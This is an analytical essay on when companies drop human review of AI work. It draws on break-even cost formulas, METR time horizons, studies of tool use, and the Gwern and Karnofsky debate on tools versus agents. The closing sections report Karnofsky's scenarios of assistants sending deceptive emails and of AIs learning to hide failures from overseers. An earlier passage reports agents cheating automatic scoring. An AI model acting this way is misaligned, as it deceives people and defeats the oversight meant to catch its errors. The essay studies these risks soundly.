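Suppose a person reviews every piece of work that an AI produces, and each review costs c. The AI makes a serious error in a share e of its tasks. The reviewer catches a share d of those errors, and an error that gets through costs L. On average, then, a review saves e × d × L. It stops being worth paying for when:

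e < c / (d × L)

With a $30 review that catches 80 percent of errors, the thresholds are:

| Cost of an error | Possible example | Drop the reviewer when the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | a badly sorted internal document | 37.5% |
| $1,000 | a refund to the wrong customer | 3.75% |
| $100,000 | a faulty change to a payment system | 0.0375% |

If errors cost $100, it makes sense to stop reviewing an AI even if it gets more than a third of its tasks wrong. For the payment system, an AI that makes one error in a thousand tasks still needs a reviewer. The break-even point varies a thousandfold with the cost of an error, so "considerably worse" can't be a single level of quality.

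Under this rule, high-stakes decisions are the last to lose their human reviewer. That seems to contradict Sotala and Yampolskiy, who expected autonomous systems to take over where the stakes are high. But in their examples delay also causes losses, and these belong in c, the cost of a review. Suppose each approval in the $100,000 row also delays a trade and loses the firm $2,970. The review then costs $3,000, and the threshold rises from 0.0375 percent to 3.75 percent, the same as for the $1,000 errors. Traders and missile crews might therefore drop the reviewer early, while a hospital where errors do as much damage but there is more time would keep one.

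The thresholds can rise even if the AI does not improve. In Advanced Chess, the human reviewer can spoil good results, so the calculation needs another term to account for this. If a reviewer wrongly changes one correct result in a thousand, the threshold in the $100,000 row rises to about 0.16 percent, more than four times its earlier value, even though the review costs the same. Gwern also expected reviewers to lose their skills, like drivers who have followed GPS directions for years. If they came to catch only 20 percent of errors instead of 80, every threshold would be four times as high.

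The rule works less well for Gwern's rare disasters, because it uses an average cost, which is a poor guide for a company that a single error could bankrupt. Copies of one AI may also share a flaw and repeat the same error a thousand times before anyone notices. A cautious company would keep reviewing the AI's work for longer than the rule suggests, or check only a sample of it. Sampling would still let the AI act without approval in most cases.

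### METR's time horizons

To turn these thresholds into a pace, we need to know how quickly error rates fall. The best long record comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents complete tasks by themselves. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. They then run each agent on the same tasks, normally six times per task, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

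In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The first five rows below use those estimates, and the sixth uses the corrected figure from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary current to October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
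| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | not given in the summary |

AI Directory gives a rough figure of 30 seconds for late 2022, around the launch of ChatGPT. So the horizon of the best models grew from under a minute to about a day and a half of work in a little over three years.

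The later figures are less certain than the earlier ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the results. GPT-5's horizon was 55 percent longer on the new task set than on the old one. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert, as of October METR still had no horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

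METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which an agent should succeed four times out of five. It is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but the two have grown at very similar rates. Metavert infers that the 50 percent horizon remains a roughly constant multiple of the 80 percent horizon. If so, agents reach any given task length at 80 percent reliability a fairly fixed time after they reach it at 50 percent.

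METR expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability but doesn't publish a horizon for 99 percent reliability, and the payment system in the example needs 99.96 percent. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### From thresholds to months

We can estimate the higher levels by assuming that failures arrive at a constant rate per unit of task length, like punctures on a long road. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of T then completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T), and its error rate is:

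e = 1 − 0.5^(t/T)

With this formula, the agent's error rate falls below 37.5 percent on tasks shorter than about 68 percent of its 50 percent horizon. It falls below 3.75 percent on tasks shorter than 5.5 percent, and below 0.0375 percent on tasks shorter than about 0.05 percent, of the horizon.

For a task that takes a person one hour, the company whose errors cost $100 can drop its reviewer when the horizon reaches about an hour and a half. In METR's series, the horizon passed that length between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. If errors cost $1,000, the horizon has to reach 18 hours, which is longer than METR's tasks can measure reliably. If they cost $100,000, it has to reach roughly 1,850 hours, close to a full working year.

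The time between these points doesn't depend on the length of the task. The horizon has to double about 3.6 times to get from the $100 threshold to the $1,000 threshold, and about 10.3 times to get from the $100 threshold to the $100,000 threshold. How long that takes depends on which doubling time we use:

| Doubling time of the horizon | $1,000 errors follow $100 errors by | $100,000 errors follow $100 errors by |
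|---|---|---|
| six months, as a round number | 22 months | 62 months |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 23 months | 66 months |
| 129 days (METR's current trend since 2023) | 15 months | 44 months |
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 11 months | 30 months |

The 129-day figure is the most recent, and Metavert gives its 95 percent confidence interval as 104 to 158 days. That range corresponds to 12 to 19 months for the shorter gap and 35 to 53 months for the longer one. The 89-day figure comes from METR's January estimates and covers a shorter period.

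So if two companies followed the rule exactly and paid the same for reviews, the one with expensive errors would drop its reviewers at least two and a half years after the one with cheap errors, even with very fast progress.

### If failures don't arrive at a constant rate

The constant failure rate is a convenient assumption, and there is some evidence against it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came at a constant rate, they would be spread much more evenly across the tasks. It seems that GPT-5 could do some of these tasks and couldn't do others.

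Variation in the agent's error rate between tasks could speed up agentization or slow it down. If a company can tell which tasks the agent always gets right, it can stop reviewing those immediately, long before the average error rate is low enough to stop reviewing everything. If it can't, a few tasks beyond the agent's ability may keep the average too high for years.

An agent may also become less likely to fail once it has got through the early steps of a task. A simple way to model this is to replace t/T in the formula with (t/T)^k, where k is less than 1, which divides the number of doublings between thresholds by k. If k is 0.7, the 3.6 and 10.3 doublings become about 5.2 and 14.7, and at 129 days per doubling the gaps grow from 15 and 44 months to 22 and 62. Such an agent does better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, but it fails more often on short ones, which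 a careful company would want to start with.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Automatic scoring can also miss cheating, so a company that relied on it alone could accept illegitimate work. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate.

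An employer may therefore see slower progress on its own work than METR's trend suggests. Suppose a company's agents complete a quarter of its three-hour tasks unaided, and half of them seven months later.

Under the illustrative rule, monitoring would meet the $100 threshold, with a failure rate of 21 percent against a limit of 37.5 percent, while the serving code would fall far short. None of these figures comes close to meeting the $1,000 threshold. An unfinished task isn't necessarily a hidden error, though, because a researcher may see at a glance that the agent has failed, which costs little. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so people were already directing a lot of machine work that they couldn't yet leave unsupervised.

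Assuming a constant failure rate, the 50 percent horizon on this company's work doubled from 1.5 hours to 3 in those seven months. At that rate, rather than the doubling every four months or so in METR's current trend, the two gaps would grow to about 25 and 72 months. If real workplaces are like this one, estimates based on METR's horizons are too optimistic about when a particular employer can stop checking.

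### A different date for every job

A company also has to find out its agent's error rate, and when errors are expensive, the agent may be reliable enough before the company can confirm it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the threshold, the company needs 7 flawless tasks in a row if an error costs $100, 79 if it costs $1,000 and about 8,000 if it costs $100,000. At 20 tasks a day, 8,000 tasks would take 400 working days. By then the company will probably have replaced the model, and it can't be sure that the old record applies to the new one.

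Sotala's "soon" is therefore plausible for some jobs and not for others. It fits work where errors do little harm, or where a delay does about as much harm as a mistake. Where errors are serious and there is time to check, the same economic argument gives people a reason to stay in the loop for years after agents have become common elsewhere. As Gwern said, speed increases the pressure to remove humans everywhere, but when it makes sense to remove them depends on how much harm errors do and how reliable the AI is. The argument therefore implies that different jobs would switch to agents at different times, over a long period.

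It also leaves open how much work people would eventually hand over to AI. None of the three writers named an ordinary job that people would keep however good the AI became, and Gwern's exceptions only delay or block adoption in particular places. Drexler's limit, which covers strategic decisions, would need some basis other than the reviewer's wages.

This reading would be weaker if companies paid people for years to check reliable, low-stakes work when no law required it, because that would mean habit or distrust mattered more than cost. It would also be weaker if companies stopped reviewing high-stakes work that wasn't urgent as early as they stopped reviewing low-stakes work, because that would mean they weren't weighing the harm errors could do.

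## Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

The economic case for dropping the reviewer depends on the cost of people's time. Gwern also had an argument that would hold even if reviewers worked instantly and for free. He thought a system that could choose its own inputs, training data and experiments would give better answers than one that couldn't. If so, even someone who wants only advice should prefer an agent, because it would give better advice than Karnofsky's tool, which he meant for that purpose.

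"Action" here means any choice a system makes that affects what it computes or learns, including many that nobody outside the computer would notice.

### Five levels of action

Gwern sorted these choices into five levels, starting with those a neural network makes while it works out a single answer. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which developers set by training it on examples. Some networks can go over the hard parts of a problem repeatedly and decide when to stop. Their designers penalize each repetition slightly, because otherwise the networks would spend as long as they could on every problem. This level also includes consulting an outside database or program and using attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others.

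The second level is training, which changes the network a little after each small batch of examples. Developers usually fix the size of these changes in advance, but another program can learn to choose the size or to pick the next batch.

At the third level, the system chooses its data. An image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat may learn to answer "dog" every time, and it would do better if it could request more photos of cats. Choosing can also greatly reduce the amount of data a system needs. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. If it tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it always tests halfway between the highest temperature at which the glue held and the lowest at which it failed, it needs ten. In general, for an error of ε, the number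 of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

The fourth level is the design of the network, such as how many layers it has. A program can try many designs and keep those that train well. Gwern opened this part with a forecast by the AI researcher François Chollet, one of the few in the debate to include a date. In January 2019, Chollet suspected that in less than ten years automated search would entirely replace the training and design tricks that researchers had published since 2015.

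The system acts on something outside itself only at the fifth level. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games didn't contain. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that earned a reward.

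Gwern also imagined a robot arm learning to grip. A record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system limited to that record would have no successes to learn from. A system that can test its best guess, adjust it and test again will eventually succeed. Records of experts lack examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A Go program trained only on expert games can therefore go badly wrong against a strategy too poor for any of those experts to have played.

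Most of this falls well short of the Agent AI that Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed. Nobody wants to approve the size of each adjustment during training, and a network that chooses its own training examples still can't send an email. Even a program that learned Go by playing can display its best move and let a person place the stone. Developers can therefore sell a system as a tool even if they trained it as an agent.

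### The superset proof

Gwern gave a short proof, which he called trivial, that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate its answer, which makes it a tool. It therefore does at least as well as a tool and can do better where acting helps.

In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and V(s) the quality of the answers that strategy s produces. Since A contains everything in T:

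max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T

This is true, but it compares the best strategies that exist, and a developer gets only the strategy that training finds. Gwern therefore assumed that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where acting is useless. He also assumed that, where acting is useful, the agent has a long enough horizon for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. He acknowledged that someone could accept the proof and still think the best agent and the best tool are equally intelligent.

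The assumptions matter because an agent has more to learn. Let G be the advantage of the best possible agent over the best possible tool, and let S be how far a trained system falls short of the best of its kind. The agent is better in practice only if:

G > S(agent) − S(tool)

Suppose the best possible tool would answer 80 questions out of 100 correctly and the best possible agent 95. If training leaves the tool 5 short of its best and the agent 30 short, the tool will score 75 and the agent 65. Gwern conceded much of this, writing that agents are harder to build, can need far more computing power to train, and use up data on their extra choices. But he expected agents to do better in the long run, with a lead that would probably grow as computers and datasets got bigger.

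### The pace this implies

Gwern gave no timetable, but we can infer one from the argument. A developer who wants better answers can add whichever actions improve them, without waiting for customers to ask for an agent, change their procedures or trust the system. The lag is therefore close to zero once G exceeds the agent's extra shortfall. Gwern seems to have thought that many systems had already passed that point, since he described the agent's advantage as "often realized in practice".

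On this reading, the systems that gave the best answers in any year from about 2016 should have been ones that developers had trained to act. Several years in which the best systems came from passive training on fixed data would count against this reading.

Gwern's revisions make it harder to say what he had predicted by then. His index page, *‘AI safety’ tag*, dates the essay to 2016. LessWrong's page on the topic, *Tool AI*, lists a link to it from 5 May 2019, with the subtitle "The Power of Agency". Beyond that, we can date its passages only by what they mention:

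| Passage | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|
| Trend towards networks built mainly on attention, "as of 2018" | 2018 |
| Chollet's forecast | January 2019 |
| Footnote about a talk on YouTube's recommendations | May 2019 |
| Remark on how well GPT-3 imitates agents | mid-2020 |
| Some of the papers cited on training and data selection | 2021 and 2022 |

The dates of cited papers can show that a passage was written late but not that it was written early, because Gwern could have cited a 2016 paper at any time since. Most of the papers he lists for the five levels date from 2016 to 2018, so the levels probably do too. The superset proof mentions nothing that can be dated, but it's reasonable to guess that it was part of the early essay, given how much of the essay depends on it.

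The essay's summary calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This is close to what developers ended up doing, which was to train on text first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. The sentence would be an important forecast if it dated from 2016, but it is undated and could be from 2022, so it can't count as one.

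### 2020 to 2023, when passive prediction worked

GPT-3 learned from a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it or running any experiments. For the next three years, the largest gains came from doing the same thing with more computing power and text. Nothing in the parts of the essay that can be dated to early on suggested this would happen. Gwern had written that a tool "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset", and that gathering more data probably wouldn't help much.

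He was right about the first level. GPT-3 is one of a family of networks built around attention, a trend he had noted by 2018. But if attention counts as acting, GPT-3 was partly an agent before anyone connected it to anything, and at this level the prediction gives no information about when people would let AI systems act for them.

A possible defence of the prediction is Gwern's remark about GPT-3 that learning by imitation is also a form of reinforcement learning, since a model can learn to behave like an agent from records of what agents did. This is a fair explanation of why language models were so easy to turn into agents, but it doesn't justify the prediction. If predicting a fixed body of text counts as reinforcement learning, then Karnofsky's predictor might count too, and no result could have counted in favour of tools.

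Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued instead that an agent could get its intelligence from a passive model. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak (2023) compared intelligence to physical strength. He is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, but with a forklift he can lift more than she can. He thought a person or an AI agent could use GPT models in the same way, for their own purposes. He estimated that 99.9 percent of the computing power behind an agent built on GPT-4 would have gone into the passive predictor, with a light layer of adaptation on top.

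In the comments, he agreed with Gwern that people would build agents and that agents would be useful, and he didn't think a person always had to be in the loop. But he claimed that tools and agents specialise more than they compete, and that training on static data is very hard to beat for turning computing power into intelligence. He wrote that a developer who wants to take 3.6 trillion training steps can't do it by having the model act and wait for a reward.

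That figure makes more sense as a count of predicted pieces of text, because developers group very many predictions into each training step. The point about waiting is still a good one. If each prediction were an action whose result took one second to arrive, a single copy of the model would need about 114,000 years, but 100,000 copies working at once would need a little over a year. Barak's objection is therefore strong where results come slowly, as in medicine or running a company, and much weaker where a computer can check the result at once.

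A commenter replied that such a predictor "can very easily be turned into an agent", gave AutoGPT as an example, and added that competition pushes people to do it. Barak's own estimate supports this, because if the agent layer takes a thousandth of the computing power, anyone with enough to run the predictor has enough to add it. So his account removes Gwern's reason for expecting agents at the frontier but still implies a short lag between a good predictor and an agent built on it.

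### Reinforcement learning returns

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In the usual version of this training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because answers can be checked quickly, and Barak's objection was weakest for tasks of that kind.

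In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (August 2025), Lin and Xu called reinforcement learning the predominant way to improve language models' reasoning. Researchers also extended it to models that write and run code as they reason, as *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes.

Lin and Xu also proved a formal version of Gwern's superset claim. They started from an earlier theorem that partly supports Barak. According to that theorem, when a model works only in text, this kind of reinforcement learning can only change the likelihood of solutions that the original model already had some chance of producing.

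Adding a tool changes this. A model with a tool can still produce anything the text-only model can, by never calling the tool. For the other half of the proof, Lin and Xu imagined a problem whose solution includes an unpredictable string of m bits that the tool can compute. The text-only model has to guess the string, and its chance of being right is 2^−m, or about one in 10^77 for 256 bits. They also argued, more practically, that a program to check ten million numbers can be written in a few dozen tokens (short pieces of text), while a model that checked them one by one in words would run out of room.

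Lin and Xu trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems with access to Python. They then gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems and compared it with a text-only model. Of the 512 problems, the Python version solved 15.4 percent (about 79) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 1.8 percent (about 9) that the text-only model had solved. Even on the problems least suited to calculation, the Python version led by about 9 percent. The text-only model seems to have been the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than from Python.

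Acting more doesn't always seem to improve a model's answers. In a further test, Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage earlier use of code. The model then ran code an average of 3.3 times per problem, up from 1.3, but its accuracy on a competition exam did not measurably change.

### What a simulator adds

The effect can be much larger when a question needs information that the model doesn't have. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. Each model answered first directly, then as an agent that could write input files for a chemistry simulator, run the simulator and read the results, with up to 24 steps per question.

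| Model | Without the simulator | With the simulator | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 97 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 104 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 110 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 77 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 62 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 23.5% | not given | not given |

Extra reasoning was a poor substitute for the simulator. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason step by step without the simulator, the model wrote 140 times as much text but gained only 6 percentage points.

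Gemini 3 Flash got worse because it often ran out of steps before it answered. The simulator's results could be very long, so the models received an outline and had to fetch the parts they needed. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini the results directly, shortened where necessary, it scored 47 percent, so its problem was mostly with navigating the output.

Zhang and colleagues concluded from the lost questions that tools never purely add to what a model can do. Lucky guessing could also explain the losses. Each question had four options, so many of the original right answers must have been guesses. If a model's earlier right answers were mostly luck, then with the simulator it would miss about the same share of those questions as of all questions. With the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 17 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without it, and 16.5 percent of all questions.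 For GPT-5.1, the figures were 41 and 46 percent.

The test also favours acting, because every question has an answer the simulator can calculate. It is good evidence that G can be large, but little evidence of whether an agent would use the simulator only when it should.

### Whether agents learn when not to act

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests that part of the superset proof almost directly. Six models answered 98.2 percent of questions correctly without a tool, but 63.5 percent when the same questions came with a related tool they didn't need. One of Meta's Llama models called the tool in 76 percent of cases and answered only 38 percent correctly. An agent that could reduce itself to a tool whenever acting was useless would have lost no accuracy.

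Training a model to act can also make it depend on acting. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) tested a mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning with code, each time both with and without running code. Running code helped on all four sets of problems, but the trained model did much worse when it couldn't run code. It still had the option of never running code, as the proof requires, but the training hadn't made it good at working that way.

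An unnecessary action can do harm in several ways. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models that had the right answer in memory and replaced it with a wrong one they had looked up. Others found nothing and reported that they had too little information, when they could have answered from memory. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a small model that went wrong on a competition problem after it received a Python tool it had little training in using.

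The kind of training that made agents better may have worsened this habit. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models trained on checkable answers used tools considerably more than other openly available models, and that tools lowered Gemini 3's score on simple questions by 11.49 percent. But the leading companies' models called tools least often, which is some evidence for Gwern's condition about data, since they presumably had the most training.

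So his proof is right about what is possible, and by 2025 agents had a large advantage on hard problems. On easy problems, S(agent) was still large enough to make some agents worse than tools.

### Which years fit

The pace inferred from Gwern fits Go from 2016, when playing against itself took AlphaGo past what it had learned from human games. It doesn't fit language models from 2020 through most of 2024. More than four years passed between GPT-3's publication in May 2020 and the release of o1, and during that time the best general systems got most of their ability from passive prediction. The pace fits the period from late 2024 to 2026 much better, though developers were still adding reinforcement learning to a predictor that had learned from text.

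Even for these later years, it's hard to tell how much of the spread of agents this argument explains. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restates the claim that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It also points out that AI companies were building agents because users wanted them and investors were excited about them. The argument is easier to assess in cases where the user wants only an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and the developer gives the model a tool anyway because the answers get better.

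In those cases the system may act only inside a sealed environment. Lin and Xu's model ran its own Python programs without anyone's approval, but it showed the reader only a solution. A company could train a medical system through millions of such actions and sell it as an adviser, and a hospital could still leave every decision to its doctors.

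## Autonomy granted step by step as trust grows

Karnofsky wrote the best-known defence of tool AI, but he also described how people could gradually let a tool act for itself. They would check its proposals for a while, find that a particular check never turned up a problem, and drop that check. If he was right, how fast tools become agents depends on how long people take to trust them with each kind of work.

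### The passage about skipping review

The idea appears in Karnofsky's 2012 essay, where he answers an objection about data. Some people argued that a tool could be dangerous even if it only scored possible actions, because it might need more data to score them well, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that his tool would take its data as given, though it might have a few simple, safe ways of getting more, which its programmers had chosen in advance. If it needed anything else, it would suggest to the user what to collect and explain why.

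He added that people could give the tool more autonomy over time through an "experimental and domain-specific process". They might let it skip particular steps of human review "after it has become clear that these steps work as intended", which presumably means after reviewers have stopped finding anything wrong.

The passage is only about collecting data. We can only infer that people would treat payments or medical treatment the same way, but the rest of the essay supports this inference. Karnofsky thought a tool mode could help people make "experiment-informed progress" towards a safe agent. He objected to launching an all-powerful agent based on an untested theory, since "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the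 theory.

### The comment beneath Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky described the process more fully in a comment beneath Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He used the example of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, and picks the actions that should bring it the most reward. No real computer could run it in full, so Karnofsky asked what people should do if somebody found an efficient approximation. He proposed four steps:

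- A. Write a program that calculates the best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but contains no code for carrying it out.
- B. Examine the policy. If it looks destructive, change the program, for example by changing what it maximises, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
- C. Carry out the policy by some means other than the AI.
- D. Repeat B and C until people are confident that they can depend on the AI's policies. After that, Karnofsky wrote, "more automation may be called for".

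These steps apply to any policy, so they are better evidence of a general view than the passage about data. Still, "may be called for" permits automation without predicting that anyone will automate.

A clothing shop could follow the same steps with a pricing program. At first the program prints a list of prices, the manager asks how they would affect sales, and an assistant types them in. After a year of sensible lists, the manager lets the program act as an agent for socks and set their price by itself. The program remains a tool for winter coats, whose prices the manager still approves because a mistake there could ruin the season.

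Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could carry out step B. AIXI's predictions combine a huge number of programs, which might represent the world in ways that no person would recognise. Even a readable description has to leave things out, because every action has far too many consequences to list. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that didn't know the music was valuable might not mention the loss.

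Karnofsky answered that he couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps's calculations either, but the map on the screen shows him what they predict. He thought software developers had solved this problem repeatedly, and that building and testing a system was faster and safer than trying to prove its safety in advance. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in Netflix's competition for recommending films. It blended 107 algorithms, which made it much harder to work out why it had recommended a particular film.

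This disagreement matters for the pace because people can gain some confidence in a plan before anyone carries it out if they can read it and see that it is sound. Otherwise, they have to wait for the results.

### Waiting for results

Karnofsky didn't say how much evidence would make it "clear" that a step works, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a company drops a check after 300 cases in a row without a serious mistake. That would make it about 95 percent confident that the system makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of cases. If the company handles r cases a day and has to wait w days to find out how each one went, then:

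lag = 300/r + w

| Job | Cases | Wait for the result | Time until the company drops the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code that automatic tests cover | 100 a day | an hour | 3 days |
| Refunding customers | 100 a day | a month | about 5 weeks |
| Approving loans | 20 a day | two years | just over 2 years |
| Choosing a new product to develop | 2 a year | three years | 153 years |

The AI makes no mistakes in any of these rows, so the differences come entirely from how quickly each job produces evidence. No company would wait 153 years for enough evidence to let an AI choose its products. It would have to rely on something else, such as how convincing the AI's reasoning looked, which brings back the dispute about readable plans.

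Karnofsky also didn't say that people would take autonomy back after a failure. But if they grant it because of a good record, it seems reasonable to infer that a bad record would cost the system some of it. In the simplest version, the company starts counting again after each serious mistake. With an error rate of e, the average number of cases it needs to reach 300 clean ones in a row is:

N = ((1 − e)^−300 − 1) / e

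N is about 350 at an error rate of 0.1 percent, 1,940 at 1 percent, and 21,400 at 2 percent. A system that improves from 2 percent to 1 percent therefore earns the company's trust eleven times sooner. Under this rule, people would keep checking a given job for a long time, then stop fairly suddenly after a small improvement in the AI.

New models also interrupt the record. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Claude Opus 4.5. If a company restarted its count with every new model at that rate, it could stop checking code and refunds but could never stop checking loans.

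Karnofsky's account implies a slow and uneven pace, with jobs that have cheap, fast tests going first and setbacks following failures. Unusually, the process starts with a record of good results rather than a level of capability. The lag could be days for one job and decades for another. He named no decision that people would always keep for themselves, so his account sets no limit on how much autonomy the tools could eventually be given.

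Another of his expectations suggests why people might not hurry to give AI autonomy. In the 2011 phone call recorded in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he expected that in any given domain, including understanding intelligence itself, a team of humans and computers would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. He didn't say how long the team would stay ahead. In chess, by Gwern's and Coey's dates, people went on helping the programs for ten to seventeen years after Deep Blue's victory. While a person still improves the results, removing that person makes the system worse as well as riskier, so even somebody who fully trusted the AI would have little reason to do it.

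### The race he called reckless

Karnofsky knew that people might not be this patient. In the 2012 essay, he discussed the argument that they would build agents to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He didn't deny that this could happen, but he argued that it would be a poor reason to support the Singularity Institute.

Karnofsky wrote that, according to conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure that it will help. He thought a programmer who launched an AGI as an agent to gain power would be deliberately ignoring this out of "shortsighted greed", and probably wouldn't slow the project down to use the institute's safety theory either. He thought the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

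This is a fair point against the institute's research, but it doesn't settle how fast tools would become agents. Karnofsky's view in 2012 was that people who follow conventional wisdom would move gradually. If enough people ignore that wisdom, agents will spread as fast as those people can build them, and he didn't estimate how many would. A rush to agents would therefore show that many people had ignored it, but not that he was wrong about how cautious people behave.

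He also seems to have pictured the racer as an unusually reckless programmer. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) describes a more ordinary pressure. It warns that as autonomous systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on "expensive human verification of AI decisions" or risk losing to competitors. A manager in that position may not be greedy, and if every competitor has already dropped human verification, dropping it has become conventional wisdom in that business.

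### Karnofsky changes his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky, who was working on the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research and charities, announced that he had changed his mind about the risks of AI. He summarized the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explained how his view of tools had changed.

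Part of the change was technical. In May 2011 he had written to Tallinn that a program could learn chess by trial and error, but that he found it hard to imagine the same process producing an AGI, because that would seem to need a perfect simulation of the entire real world. He also thought people had written the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs more or less directly. By 2016 he had learned more about reinforcement learning, and he thought it might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. He also thought reinforcement learning and deep learning (training large neural networks) made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely.

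The rest of Karnofsky's change of mind concerned other people's opinions. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments, and his best guess was that these involved the distinction between tools and agents. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then drew a lot of attention, but he didn't see any AI researchers answer it with an argument like his. This made him doubt that the distinction was important. The lack of such responses is weaker evidence than the technical point, since researchers may not have thought about the question.

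He wrote that he saw a greater risk than before that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he didn't give up on it completely. That matters a lot for the pace, because if developers can build an agent sooner than an equally good tool, there may be no long period in which people use the tool and learn to trust it. This conclusion is an inference that he didn't draw in the 2016 document.

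In later essays on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky changed his account of how people would behave. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he assumed that people would continually push AI systems to be more autonomous and ambitious. One example was an assistant with a web browser and limited permission to spend from its user's bank account. The user types a request for a great TV at a great price. If such assistants began sending deceptive emails to get a discount, Karnofsky expected AI companies to notice and stop them, but he worried that the companies would stop only the behaviour they could detect.

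Karnofsky (2023) developed this worry into a story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on 13 January 2023. The companies in the story do much of what he had recommended in 2012. They start with modest products such as customer service, find problems, and train the AI not to cause them. Later they use AI in research, and then give it open-ended instructions, such as designing a car that outsells existing ones. At each stage, known incidents become less frequent. One character points to a chart of the decline and says that a big enough model should essentially never have an incident. Another answers that the AIs may be getting better at not being caught.

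Karnofsky called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well. It's a serious problem for the test he proposed in 2012, because a system that works and one that hides its failures can produce the same record.

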